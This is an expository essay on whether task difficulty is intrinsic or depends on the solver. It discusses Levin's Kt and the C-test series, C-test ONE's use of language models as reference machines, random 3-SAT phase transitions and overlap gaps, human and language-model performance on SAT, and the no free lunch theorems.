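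The definition still needs a reference machine to measure lengths and count steps. Hernández-Orallo considers two division algorithms that are equally short and equally fast overall, but one divides a particular pair of numbers quickly and the other slowly. The machine determines which algorithm counts as best, and therefore how difficult it is to divide that pair.

### The original C-test

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado built the C-test, an intelligence test based on these ideas. Examinees have to continue letter series like those in IQ tests. The researchers generated the series with programs for a very simple computer and graded each series by its Kt.

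Any series can continue in any way, because for every possible continuation, some program prints the letters shown followed by that continuation. The C-test therefore accepts an item only if every program of nearly minimal length that fits the letters shown produces the same continuation. The series *a, b, b, c, c* fails this rule. If the pattern is "the *n*th letter *n* times", the next letter is *c*, but if it is "one *a*, then every letter twice", the next letter is *d*, and the two patterns are about equally long to describe. Showing more letters usually removes the ambiguity. The rule assumes that simpler patterns should be preferred, which many philosophers of induction dispute.

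Hernández-Orallo reports that in preliminary experiments, people's success fell as Kt rose and was very low at difficulties of 8 and above. Their scores also correlated with their results on an IQ test. So Kt, calculated from the items alone with a toy computer as the reference machine, ranked letter series roughly by how hard people found them.

### C-test ONE

A toy computer has no access to anything people know. The series "William I, William II, Henry I" is easy for anyone who has learned the kings and queens of England, but a toy computer can only treat it as an arbitrary string of letters. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) replaces the toy computer with a language model. The new test, C-test ONE, was released in October 2026.

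Programs for this reference machine are instructions in ordinary language or pseudocode. Their length is not the number of words but how improbable the model finds them. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word, and a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, while one with probability 1/1024 costs ten. Running time is the number of tokens the model produces, including its reasoning. The difficulty of an item is its conditional Kt,

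$$Kt(s \mid t) = \min_p \{c(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau(p \mid t)\},$$

where *t* stands for the terms the examinee sees, *s* for the terms that follow and *c* for the cost in bits. The minimum is over all hints *p* that lead the reference machine from *t* to *s*. If the machine continues the series correctly without a hint, the first term is zero.

A second model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, composed the items. For each one, it wrote a rule, such as alternating between Michelin star levels, basic tastes and days of the week, and checked that the rule reliably produced the same series. It then looked for shorter ways to state the rule, and for rival rules that fitted the opening terms but continued differently. The test shows enough terms that every known rival takes clearly longer to describe than the intended rule. Finally, an item was certified if the reference machine could produce the continuation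 when given some hint. The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, an open model that can run on one modest graphics card. Of 151 items, 107 gave a consistent series, 71 of those had no serious rival, and Qwen3-14B certified 51.

The Michelin item begins "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday" and shows 13 terms, which include all three star levels but only four tastes. The shortest known description of the whole series is 131.5 bits long, but a solver that has seen the opening doesn't need most of it. Without a hint, Qwen3-14B went back to "sweet" after the fourth taste. The 30.8-bit hint "basic tastes" led to the same mistake. The 31.6-bit hint "5 basic tastes" worked, because it implies a fifth taste, umami. Qwen3-14B used 1,184 tokens with that hint, which adds 10.2 bits of search effort, for a total of 41.8 bits.

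Twelve language models, from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, then took the test. Each had three attempts per item and had to give the next five terms without an error. On the Michelin item, 14 of the 36 attempts were correct, and the most common wrong answer was the same as Qwen3-14B's, with four tastes instead of five.

Over the 51 certified items, the Spearman correlation between Kt and the success rate was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and −1 would mean that success always falls as Kt rises. For individual models, the correlation ranged from −0.37 to −0.75. Hernández-Orallo also defined each model's ability, in bits, as the difficulty at which its fitted success rate is one half. For the ten models that appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many other benchmarks, the rankings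 by ability and by index score correlated at +0.76.

A small model can certify items that much stronger models fail, because it starts with a hint and only has to carry it out. The hardest certified item has a Kt of about 380 bits, while the fitted success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest examinee, falls below one third at 190. Ten items lie above that point. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, and for seven of the ten, none of the six strongest models succeeded on most attempts. With so few items, it is uncertain where the region beyond GPT-5.6 Sol begins, and the model's true success rate there could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Results for Anthropic's models are also less clear, because many of the cryptic hard items triggered their safety filters and other models supplied some of the answers. Counting the missing answers as missing, not as failures, leaves the overall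 correlation at −0.79.

These results are good evidence that a description's length in bits predicts failure, but weak evidence for the search-time part of Levin's formula. Leaving out the running time only changes the correlation with success from −0.79 to −0.78. The largest token budget for certifying an item adds less than 14 bits, and even a million tokens would add only 20. Simpler measures also correlated fairly well with success, at −0.70 for the number of characters in the full description with the lowest bit count and −0.68 for the bit count of the opening terms. A test that resampled the items could not clearly separate the opening-terms measure from Kt. Hernández-Orallo keeps the running time for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in longer, interactive tasks.

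The check for rival rules also missed simpler ones in three of the 51 items. For example, one series consists of the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, but the five terms shown are all below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci numbers fit just as well. On these three items, examinees tended to agree on the same "wrong" answer. Excluding them strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

### Is the scale still intrinsic?

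Hernández-Orallo calls this measure of difficulty intrinsic because it comes from the items and not from the success rates of a population. Unlike a class's failure rate, an item's Kt doesn't change when stronger examinees are added and is available before anyone has solved the item. But the reference machine is itself a solver, and it learned from human writing.

Hernández-Orallo answers that there were always infinitely many reference machines to choose from, and that using a language model makes the numbers meaningful for both people and current AI. The paper lists the bias towards English and Western culture as a limitation, and proposes using a different composer and reference machine for other languages and cultures. It also offers evidence that changing the machine mostly multiplies the measurements by a constant. Abilities measured with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, were about 1.46 times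 those measured with Qwen3-14B. Abilities measured with Phi-4-reasoning, from a different developer, were about the same as those measured with Qwen3-14B. The correlations between the three sets of abilities were at least 0.985.

That is reassuring for ranking examinees, whose abilities are averaged over many items, but it doesn't apply to individual items. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning both certified 28 of them. Among these, item 0006 takes 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4-reasoning, while item 0126 takes 66 bits on Qwen3-14B and 8 on Phi-4-reasoning. For item 0126, Qwen3-14B needed the hint "US officer pay grades", and Phi-4-reasoning needed no hint. The order of these two items depends on what each model has learned or can recognise.

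The 2*c* rule guarantees little here. Number 0006 moved by 91 bits, so if we treat the two models as ordinary reference machines, two items are sure to keep their order only if they differ by more than 182 bits. The median certified item has a Kt of 101 bits. The models agree much more closely than this worst case, but the invariance theorem doesn't explain why. A more likely explanation is that both models learned from similar text.

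Hernández-Orallo also tested whether Kt is biased towards the model used as the reference machine, by giving both reference models the 28 shared items to solve. Each model's successes correlated more strongly with its own Kt than with the other's, by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. For the twelve other models, the two scales predicted success almost equally well. The sample is small, but these results are what we would expect if Kt measures difficulty for a class of similar solvers, plus a small component specific to the reference machine.

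C-test ONE is therefore independent of its examinees but not of solvers in general, which is closest to the position that each class of solvers has one difficulty ordering. We don't know how wide the class is, because all twelve examinees were language models and no people took the test. Culture can even affect which answer is correct. One rival rule that Gemini wrote for the Michelin item used the six tastes of Ayurveda, the traditional Indian system of medicine. On Qwen3-14B, every rival has a description length of at least 165 bits, compared with 131.5 for the intended rule, so the item passed and "umami" is the right answer. On a reference machine trained mostly on texts that count six tastes, the Ayurveda rule could have the shorter description.

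## Random constraint puzzles and the point where they become hard

The twelve models that took C-test ONE were trained on similar text, which may be why the same items were hard for all of them. A stronger test of intrinsic difficulty would give one kind of puzzle to solvers with less in common. Random logical formulas suit this test because they have no subject matter that a solver could already know. Researchers have given them to search programs, people and language models.

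### Random 3-SAT and its threshold

To build a random 3-SAT formula, pick three different variables out of *n*, negate each with probability one half, and join them with "or". Repeat this until there are *m* clauses. The number to watch is the ratio of clauses to variables, *m*/*n*. Each clause rules out one of the eight ways of setting its three variables, so any given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. Since there are $2^n$ assignments, the expected number that satisfy the whole formula is

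$$2^n (7/8)^m.$$

Each variable in a random 3-SAT formula doubles the expected number of satisfying assignments, and each clause multiplies it by 7/8. With 100 variables, the expected number is about three billion billion for 200 clauses and 0.00002 for 600. The two effects cancel at about 5.19 clauses per variable, so almost every large formula above that ratio is unsatisfiable.

The switch happens earlier, at a ratio of about 4.267 clauses per variable. A formula with 100 variables and 427 clauses has about 220,000 solutions on average, but a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions raise that average, and many others have none. As *n* grows, the switch becomes sharper, until nearly all formulas just below the threshold are satisfiable and nearly all just above it are not.

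Ehud Friedgut proved in 1999 that the switch is abrupt, but his theorem allowed the ratio at which it happens to drift as formulas grow. In 2026, Carenini and then OpenAI proved that this ratio settles at a fixed threshold for every clause length from three upwards. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) gives a readable version of OpenAI's proof. Neither proof determines the threshold's value. The figure of 4.267 comes from a method in statistical physics that still lacks a full mathematical justification.

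OpenAI's proof relies on frozen variables, which have the same value in every solution. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen at values that make the clause false. If *f* of the *n* variables are frozen, the probability of this is $(f/2n)^3$. That is one in 8,000 when a tenth of the variables are frozen, and about one in 16 when four fifths are. Frozen variables also hinder a solver that guesses, because no later choice can make up for a wrong guess about one of them.

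### Why backtracking search gets stuck there

The classic way to solve such formulas is the Davis–Putnam procedure, from the early 1960s. It guesses a value for one variable, deletes every clause that the guess satisfies, and removes the terms that are now false from the remaining clauses. If a clause has only one term left, that term must be true, so its variable needs no guess. If a clause has no terms left, the procedure goes back to its last guess and tries the other value.

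The earlier example, (*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *a* or *c* or *d*) and (not *b* or not *c* or not *d*), can be solved without backtracking. Guessing that *a* is true satisfies the first clause and shortens the second to (*c* or *d*). Guessing that *c* is false satisfies the third and forces *d* to be true, which completes a solution.

At low ratios of constraints to variables, most runs find a solution quickly, since there are many solutions and few guesses rule them all out. At high ratios there is usually no solution, but contradictions appear after a few guesses, so each one eliminates a large part of the search. Near the threshold between the two, there are few solutions or none, and a contradiction often appears only after the procedure has set many variables. It then has to undo its guesses one by one. The sudden loss of solutions, together with the peak in search time, is a hardness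 phase transition.

In the 1980s some computer scientists thought NP-complete problems were easy on average. Lenka Zdeborová's doctoral thesis, *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (2008), traces this view to results showing that, for one way of generating random formulas, the Davis–Putnam procedure takes only polynomial time on average. In their 1991 paper *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor set out to find the hard instances.

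Cheeseman and colleagues began with Hamilton circuits, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. As networks get denser, they go from almost never having a circuit to almost always having one, and backtracking search took longest at the density where this changes. In theory, that is about six links per point for a network of 100 points. Earlier researchers had reported that colouring a network so that no neighbours match was almost always easy. Cheeseman's group first removed everything that could be settled without search, such as points with fewer neighbours than there are colours. In the networks that remained, difficulty peaked clearly at an average of about 5.4 neighbours per point for three colours.

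Cheeseman and colleagues attributed the difficulty at the boundary to the many "almost solutions" there, which break only a few constraints but differ greatly from each other. A backtracking program can't tell these from real solutions until it has nearly finished. They expected any search based on local information to have the same trouble.

They also suggested that phase transitions might help explain why NP-complete problems are harder than those in P. They had found no transition for 2-SAT, which has two terms per clause and can be solved in polynomial time. But the following year Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed proved that random 2-SAT does have a sharp threshold, at exactly one clause per variable. A sudden loss of solutions is therefore not enough to make a problem hard.

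The evidence for random 3-SAT became much stronger in 1992, when Mitchell, Selman and Levesque published large-scale experiments in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*. Random formulas were often surprisingly easy, but they became hard with the right distribution and parameter values. The median running time of backtracking peaked at about 4.25 clauses per variable, and formulas near this ratio soon became standard test cases for new algorithms.

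### Hard instances in the easy region

The median difficulty of a set of formulas doesn't show how hard the hardest ones are. In *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, Gent and Walsh (1994) generated formulas whose clauses varied in length, a type generally considered easy. They solved 1,000 formulas with 100 variables at each ratio of clauses to variables. The median number of search branches peaked at only nine, at a ratio of 4.0, where the worst formula took 623. But at a ratio of 2.6, where 99.4% of formulas were satisfiable, one took 9,471. With 150 variables, the worst formula at 2.6 took 981,018 branches, over a hundred times as many as the worst at the ratio where the median peaked.

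Standard random 3-SAT has such cases too, though they are much rarer. Among 100,000 formulas with 50 variables at a ratio of 2.0, all satisfiable, one took 98,996 branches. The hardest formula at a ratio of 4.5, where the median was highest, took 1,238.

The amount of search also depended heavily on the solver. On one satisfiable formula with 100 variables, a version of the procedure with fewer simplification rules took more than 350 million branches and about a week. That is more than it needed for a thousand formulas of the same size from the hard region of 3-SAT combined. The version with more rules needed at most 9,471 branches.

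Gent and Walsh then shuffled the clauses of that formula, renamed its variables and swapped some of them with their negations throughout. These changes don't affect the logic, yet the weaker program now found a solution on its first branch in more than half of the versions. In the original version, its first guess had led to a part of the search with no solution, and it had spent almost the whole week failing to prove that, although a proof with only two branches existed. So the formula was hard for this program only in some versions.

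The peak depends on how one draws the formulas. *Single-solution Random 3-SAT Instances* reports that, for formulas with exactly one solution, the running time of several algorithms, including backtracking and local search, rises steadily as the ratio of clauses to variables falls, with no peak in the middle. Running time also grows much faster with size for these formulas when they have few clauses than for ordinary random 3-SAT at the threshold. This makes sense if difficulty depends on how much the clauses reveal about where the solutions are. An ordinary random formula with few clauses has many solutions, but when there is only one, having few clauses means there is little information about where it is.

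The ratio is a good measure of difficulty in one respect, since anyone can calculate it before solving the formula. But it predicts how much computation is typically needed to solve formulas drawn in a particular way, and is much less informative about any single formula.

### Clusters of solutions

When clauses are long, random formulas can become hard to solve far below the satisfiability threshold. For clauses with *K* terms, where *K* is large, the threshold is close to $2^K \ln 2$ clauses per variable, but the best fast algorithms stop working at about $(2^K/K)\ln K$. For *K* = 10, these values are about 710 and 236. In between, a solution almost certainly exists, but no known polynomial-time algorithm reliably finds one. This was still true in October 2026, when *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* described the gap.

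Near the point where the algorithms stop finding solutions, the solutions split into clusters. Within a cluster, any solution can be turned into any other by changing a few variables at a time without breaking a clause. Reaching another cluster requires changing a fixed fraction of all the variables, and every route passes through assignments that break many clauses.

Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, explains why this does not settle the matter. The clusters near that point contain all but a tiny share of the solutions, and the exceptions may form bridges between clusters. An algorithm doesn't have to find a typical solution, so it might well find one of the exceptions. A stronger kind of clustering, which leaves no exceptions, is known only at much higher ratios.

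With short clauses, some algorithms get further than clustering would suggest. Survey propagation, which passes numerical messages between clauses and variables to estimate which values are safe, is very effective when *K* is small. Gamarnik considers it entirely possible that survey propagation, or even a simpler relative, solves the problem for small *K*. For large *K*, mathematicians have proved that survey propagation fails above the point where the other algorithms stop working.

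### What an overlap gap rules out

The overlap-gap property describes the clustering of solutions precisely enough to prove a theorem about algorithms. An instance has this property if any two of its near-best solutions are either close together or far apart, with no pair at intermediate distances. The version used in proofs also compares solutions of different but related instances.

Suppose that formulas have 1,000 variables, and that near-best solutions always differ in at most 100 variables or at least 300. Suppose also that an algorithm is stable, meaning that replacing one clause changes at most 150 variables in its answer. Now suppose we run it on a random formula, then replace the clauses one at a time, running it again after each change, until none of the original clauses remain. Solutions to two unrelated formulas are always far apart, so the last answer differs from the first in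 at least 300 variables. If every answer along the way is near-best, the difference from the first answer starts at zero and can never be between 100 and 300, so at some step it must jump by at least 200. A stable algorithm's answer can change by at most 150 variables per step, so the algorithm must fail to find a near-best solution to at least one of the formulas.

This rules out a large class of algorithms without assuming that P and NP differ. The class includes local algorithms, which set each variable using only its surroundings, and low-degree polynomials, which calculate the answer from the input with formulas of limited complexity. It also includes a well-known quantum method for optimisation problems.

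Some researchers came to see the property as a sign of hardness for every fast algorithm, mostly because it appears where progress has stopped. One example is finding a large group of people who all know each other in a club of *N* members, where each pair is acquainted with probability one half. The largest such group has about $2\log_2 N$ people. Richard Karp pointed out in 1976 that a simple method finds one about half that size, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that does better. In a closely related problem, finding a large set of points with no links between them in a sparse random network, known algorithms also reach only about half the maximum size, and the property appears exactly where they get stuck.

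### Easy problems with the same gap

Random XOR-SAT was the known exception, because its solutions have an overlap gap but the problem is easy. Each clause requires either an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. The problem is easy because adding two clauses together eliminates the variables they share. For example, if an odd number of *a*, *b* and *c* are true, and an even number of *a*, *b* and *d*, then exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, repeats this until every variable is settled. It takes roughly *n*³ steps for *n* variables and clauses, with no search.

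The theorem about stable algorithms still holds, because Gaussian elimination isn't stable. Changing a single "odd" to "even" in the puzzle can change a large part of the solution it finds. Researchers mostly set XOR-SAT aside as a special case, since its algebraic structure was known to make other predictions of hardness fail.

Li and Schramm (2024) later described a more ordinary exception in *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property*. The problem is to find the shortest route between two points in a random network with just enough links to connect all its points. Introductory algorithms courses teach how to solve it. Yet two near-shortest routes are almost always either identical or share almost no links. If they shared half their links, the rest would form a short loop near one end, and such networks have very few short loops.

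Li and Schramm also found a weakness in the usual proof that an overlap gap defeats an algorithm. The proof assumes that the algorithm succeeds at every step as one instance turns into another, so it rules out only algorithms that almost never fail. For shortest routes, a polynomial of degree about log *n*/log log *n* gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1, even though the overlap gap rules out near-perfect reliability for polynomials of any fixed degree.

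Two months later, in 2025, other researchers repaired part of the argument. If the gap is present with high enough probability, it also rules out low-degree polynomials that succeed only some fixed fraction of the time. The new proof covers the acquaintance problem and the related problem of unlinked points. It doesn't support the prediction for shortest routes, where the gap is absent more often, for example when the two points are directly linked. Li and Schramm think this difference may help explain why the gap predicts hardness in some problems and not in others.

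An overlap gap is therefore a property of the task, because defining it or checking for it doesn't require naming a solver. But the difficulty it causes depends on the solver. The gap stops solvers whose answers change gradually as the puzzle changes, and has no effect on a solver that can exploit some other structure.

### People on the same puzzles

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether people have trouble in the same places. Each participant worked on one of three NP-complete problems and answered yes or no to each instance.

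In the 3-SAT task, each clause was shown as a light bulb with three switches, and participants judged whether all the bulbs could be on at once. There were 64 instances with five variables and a limit of 110 seconds. In the travelling salesperson task, participants judged whether a path through 20 cities could be as short as a given length. There were 72 instances, with 40 seconds for each. The researchers compared these results with their earlier data on the knapsack problem, in which participants judged whether some of six items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. That task had 72 instances, and participants always had to wait the full 25 seconds. Average accuracy was 87% on 3-SAT, 85% on the travelling salesperson problem and 83% on the knapsack problem.

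On all three problems, people did worse near the threshold, where about half of all random instances have a solution. The odds of answering correctly there were about a fifth of the odds elsewhere for 3-SAT, an eighth for the travelling salesperson and a quarter for the knapsack. On 3-SAT, someone who gets 95% right in the easy regions would get about 80% right near the threshold. Accuracy was about the same in the easy regions on either side of the threshold.

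Time followed the peak less closely. On average, people spent about 16 seconds longer near the threshold than away from it in 3-SAT, and about 5 seconds longer in the travelling salesperson problem. But the quick instances were those with few constraints. 3-SAT instances with too many constraints took about 8 seconds longer than those at the threshold, probably because they had more clauses to read. Time did rise with the number of clauses, which had no clear effect on accuracy. In the travelling salesperson problem, there was no clear difference in time between instances with too many constraints and those at the threshold. Participants couldn't finish early in the knapsack task, so it provides no evidence about time.

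The threshold describes averages, so Franco and colleagues also used a measure for single instances, which they call instance complexity. It measures how far the target is from the best achievable result, such as the difference between the length asked about and the shortest possible path, and is unrelated to program length. It explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between instances of the travelling salesperson problem, 47% for the knapsack problem and only 17% for 3-SAT. For 3-SAT, the measure is zero for every satisfiable formula, so it can't distinguish between them. Calculating it also requires solving the instance first.

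*The neural dynamics associated with computational complexity* (Franco, Bossaerts and Murawski, 2024) repeated the knapsack test with 20 people, who each attempted 56 instances in a brain scanner. The odds of a correct answer were again lower near the threshold, about a third of those elsewhere.

The 2022 paper concludes that hardness comes partly from the problem itself, "regardless of the algorithm and the computing device used". The results do show that a quantity from research on algorithms predicts human errors on three quite different tasks. But five variables have only 32 possible assignments, far fewer than in the large formulas the theory describes.

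Guessing from the number of clauses could also explain part of the dip in accuracy at the threshold. Someone who answered "yes" when there were few clauses and "no" when there were many, without trying to solve anything, would be right almost every time away from the threshold and about half the time at it. But participants made more clicks and spent longer on harder instances, which suggests that they did more than guess. In unsatisfiable instances, they also tended to search longer when the target was close to achievable. The researchers take this as evidence that people rule out whole groups of options by logic instead of trying combinations at random.

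### Language models on random formulas

The first careful tests on language models showed a similar dip. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) used about 5,000 formulas with up to 10 variables and presented many of them as menu puzzles. Each clause became a diner with liked and disliked dishes, and the model had to choose an order that met at least one of each diner's preferences, or report that no such order existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well in the easy regions, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold.

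DeepSeek R1, a model trained to write out long reasoning before it answers, did better in the hard region than the other models did in the easy ones. Its written reasoning resembled the Davis–Putnam procedure. It guessed values, worked out what they forced, and went back to an earlier choice when it reached a contradiction. It wrote more on hard formulas. GPT-4o made one greedy pass without backtracking. The other models were more accurate when a larger share of assignments were solutions, as one would expect of solvers that partly guess, but R1's accuracy hardly depended on that share. When R1 failed, it had often stopped before finishing the search or overlooked a clause.

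These models are now old, and later tests make the pattern less clear. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5. One experiment used formulas with 75 variables, 320 at each of five ratios between 3.5 and 5.5. MiniSat, a standard solver, made the most guesses near a ratio of 4.26. The models had to report their own guess counts, which showed no such peak. A model's own count is weak evidence of what it did, but accuracy didn't follow the usual pattern either. Models tended to call every formula satisfiable, and did much worse as the number of variables grew.

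A model biased towards answering "satisfiable" can look competent. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) addresses this problem by requiring a satisfying assignment along with the verdict. Zhang and colleagues instead used pairs of nearly identical formulas, only one of them satisfiable, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. Counting clauses is of little use on such a test. GPT-5 was among the best models on small formulas but did worse as the formulas grew, and the models had very limited success beyond about 25 variables. On 2-SAT, GPT-5 and two other reasoning models stayed highly accurate even with more than 50 variables. The models' performance therefore reflected the difference between a task in P and an NP-complete one, but it did not show the peak in difficulty within the harder task.

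*BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests for language models, sets difficulty partly by the ratio, which ranges from 2.5 to 4.5. That assumes formulas that are hard for a search program are also hard for a model. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested this assumption with formulas that have almost the same ratio but require very different amounts of computation from a solver.

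Verma's main formulas describe a network with a switch on every link. Each point is labeled odd or even, and the number of its switches that are on must match the label. An odd number of points are labeled odd. No setting of the switches can satisfy every point, because each switch belongs to two points, so the counts at all the points must add up to an even number. This argument is short, but standard SAT solvers don't add parities in this way. Their kind of proof has to be exponentially long if the network is well connected, while short proofs exist if it is shaped like a ladder. With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into a median of 5,550 contradictions on the well-connected networks and 117 on the ladders.

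Formulas that were harder for the solver were not consistently harder for three language models. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 were 20 and 17 percentage points more accurate on the ladders, while Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. The average difference was under two points. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, did not consistently write more on the formulas that were harder for the solver. It used all or nearly all of its 16,384-token limit every time it gave a verdict on a group of random unsatisfiable formulas that were very easy for Glucose.

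Clause order and variable names had a larger effect on one of the models. Llama 3.3 correctly judged every formula in a group encoding the question of whether *n* + 1 pigeons can have separate places in *n* holes. When Verma shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables, the model's accuracy dropped to 7%. It had probably recognised the usual way of writing this problem, or always answered "unsatisfiable" to formulas that looked like it. Shuffling had also greatly changed the amount of computation needed for Gent and Walsh's formula, but there it did so by changing the order of the search.

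Verma concludes that classical hardness is a property of an instance and a solver together. The evidence is good but limited. The models could only handle 12 to 30 variables, and up to about 24 variables the amount of work the solver does on the two networks differs only by a factor of three or four. A difference that small might not affect accuracy even if the models searched in a similar way. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. Also, if a model can write and run its own SAT solver, the same formulas would be hard for the model as for that solver, whatever difficulties the model has when reasoning in words.

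### Do these solvers agree because they search alike?

Backtracking programs, people and DeepSeek R1 all have more trouble near the threshold, but all three seem to use a similar method of guessing, drawing conclusions and going back. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for intrinsic difficulty than it would be if their methods differed. R1 may even have learned the method from descriptions of SAT solvers. Older language models also did worse near the threshold, and they showed little sign of search. However, the shortage of solutions and the failure of shortcuts such as counting clauses would be enough to explain their results.

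Agreement between algorithms that work differently is more convincing, because a peculiarity of backtracking can't explain it. *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* compares a backtracking program with two other algorithms on random formulas built around a hidden solution. WalkSAT starts with a complete random assignment and keeps flipping variables to repair broken clauses. Survey propagation passes messages. For each way of hiding the solution that was tested, all three had difficulty at about the same ratio of clauses to variables. Backtracking took longest there, WalkSAT's running time began to grow exponentially, and survey propagation stopped working.

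Even so, all three rely on local clues, using a few clauses at a time to guide them towards a solution. Cheeseman and colleagues expected this kind of search to fail. Gaussian elimination combines clauses from the whole formula, and it solves XOR-SAT easily despite the clusters. Nobody knows whether a comparable method exists for random 3-SAT. The subexponential algorithms of 2026 don't rely on local clues either, but they don't help at any feasible size. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the question, because it would concern only the hardest formulas.

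This evidence is best read as showing one difficulty ordering shared by an unusually wide class of solvers. How constrained a formula is, how many solutions it has and how they cluster are properties of the formula alone. These properties can make a formula hard for any solver that has to rely on local clues, which seems to include people as well as most practical algorithms. But the ordering holds between groups of formulas, such as those at ratios of 3 and 4.267, and not reliably between two individual formulas, where shuffling the clauses can reverse which one takes a given program longer.

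## What the no free lunch theorems show about difficulty

A logical formula contains everything a solver needs to settle it, but a learner gets the right answers for only some inputs and has to predict the rest. The answers it is given never logically determine the others. The no free lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, are about this kind of prediction. People usually cite them to argue that no method of learning is better than any other. They also imply that no task is harder to learn than another until someone decides which solvers count.

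### Every learner is right half the time

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves the theorem for learning. A target is a rule that gives each of finitely many inputs a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A learner is any procedure that uses labelled examples to predict the labels of other inputs. Wolpert counts errors only on inputs outside the examples, since a learner could simply memorise the labels it was given, and he treats all errors as equally bad. If all possible targets also have equal weight, every learner has the same average error.

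*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. In a variant of this example, suppose a learner has tried five kinds. The two hot kinds without a smell were tasty, and the three cold kinds it tried were not. The untried kinds are the two hot, smelly ones and the cold, bright, smelly one. "Hot bowls are tasty" and "hot bowls are tasty unless they smell" both fit the results so far, but they disagree about the two hot, smelly kinds.

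There are eight ways to complete the target. A learner that goes by temperature is right about all three untried kinds in one completion, two of them in three completions, one of them in another three, and none in the last, for a total of 12 correct predictions out of 24. Any other learner also gets 12, because each prediction is right in four completions and wrong in four.

Cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between learning methods, holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts it best. The theorem implies that a scientist who picked the method that predicts that data worst would do just as well, averaged over all targets.

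### Every target is equally difficult

We can also fix one completion, such as the one where all hot bowls are tasty, and vary the learner. There are eight ways to predict three labels. One gets all three right, three get two, three get one, and one gets none, so the average is again one half. The other seven completions give the same result. When we average over all ways of predicting, a target that follows temperature is exactly as difficult as one that follows no pattern, because the count is the same whether we vary the predictions or the labels.

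This also holds for learners that get feedback. In another example from Sterkenburg and Grünwald, a learner predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing how the earlier mornings turned out. There are 128 such learners and eight possible histories. For each history, 16 learners predict all three mornings correctly, so three good mornings in a row are no easier to predict than good, bad, good.

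Average accuracy differs between tasks once some learners are given more weight than others. Suppose half the learners go by temperature, and the rest are spread evenly over the eight ways of predicting. Average accuracy is then 75% if hot bowls are tasty, 42% if hot bowls are tasty unless they smell, and 25% if the temperature rule is wrong about all three untried bowls.

### The theorem for search

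In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a counterpart for search. A search problem assigns one of finitely many values to each point in a finite space. An algorithm tests points one at a time, choosing each new point based on the values found so far. Algorithms are compared after testing the same number of distinct points, regardless of computing time. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm performs equally well, including blind random search. Even if the goal is to find the highest point, always going uphill is no better than always going downhill. The theorem doesn't apply to the Davis–Putnam procedure, which inspects the clauses of a formula instead of just testing complete assignments.

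In *What makes an optimization problem hard?* (1995), Macready and Wolpert asked whether some problems are harder than others regardless of the algorithm. They first defined the hardness of a problem for one algorithm, then removed the dependence on the algorithm in two ways. Averaging over all algorithms makes every problem equally hard. Taking the best algorithm for each class of problems, much as complexity theory does, makes some classes harder than others. This second measure is of little use for a single problem, because the best algorithm for it tests the best point first, as a lookup table would.

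Some problems are also harder than others for the average algorithm. Wolpert and Macready's 1997 paper shows that, for a fixed problem, the values an average algorithm finds depend only on how many points have each value. With 1,000 points, the average algorithm needs about 500 tests to find a single winning point, but only about 100 if there are nine of them. Hardness can therefore be equal for all problems only on a measure that adjusts for these counts. The arrangement of the values makes no difference, so a smooth hill is as hard for the average algorithm as the same heights scattered at random, although a hill-climbing algorithm would do far better on the smooth hill.

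### From the theorems to solver-relativity

For learning, the theorem and its reversal together give an argument that difficulty is relative to the solver:

1. If one target is harder to learn than another, solvers do worse on it.
2. When every way of predicting counts equally, solvers do equally well on every target.
3. So targets differ in difficulty only if some solvers count more than others, presumably the good ones.
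4. A good solver is one that does well on targets in general, but when every target counts equally, no solver does better than any other.
5. So nothing singles out the solvers that should count, and difficulty depends on whom we choose.

The weak point is the assumption that every target counts equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, like earlier critics, object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The eight completions in the oatmeal example are equally likely only if tasting five kinds of bowl tells us nothing about the other three. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) points out that, on this assumption, a thousand years of blue skies would give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one.

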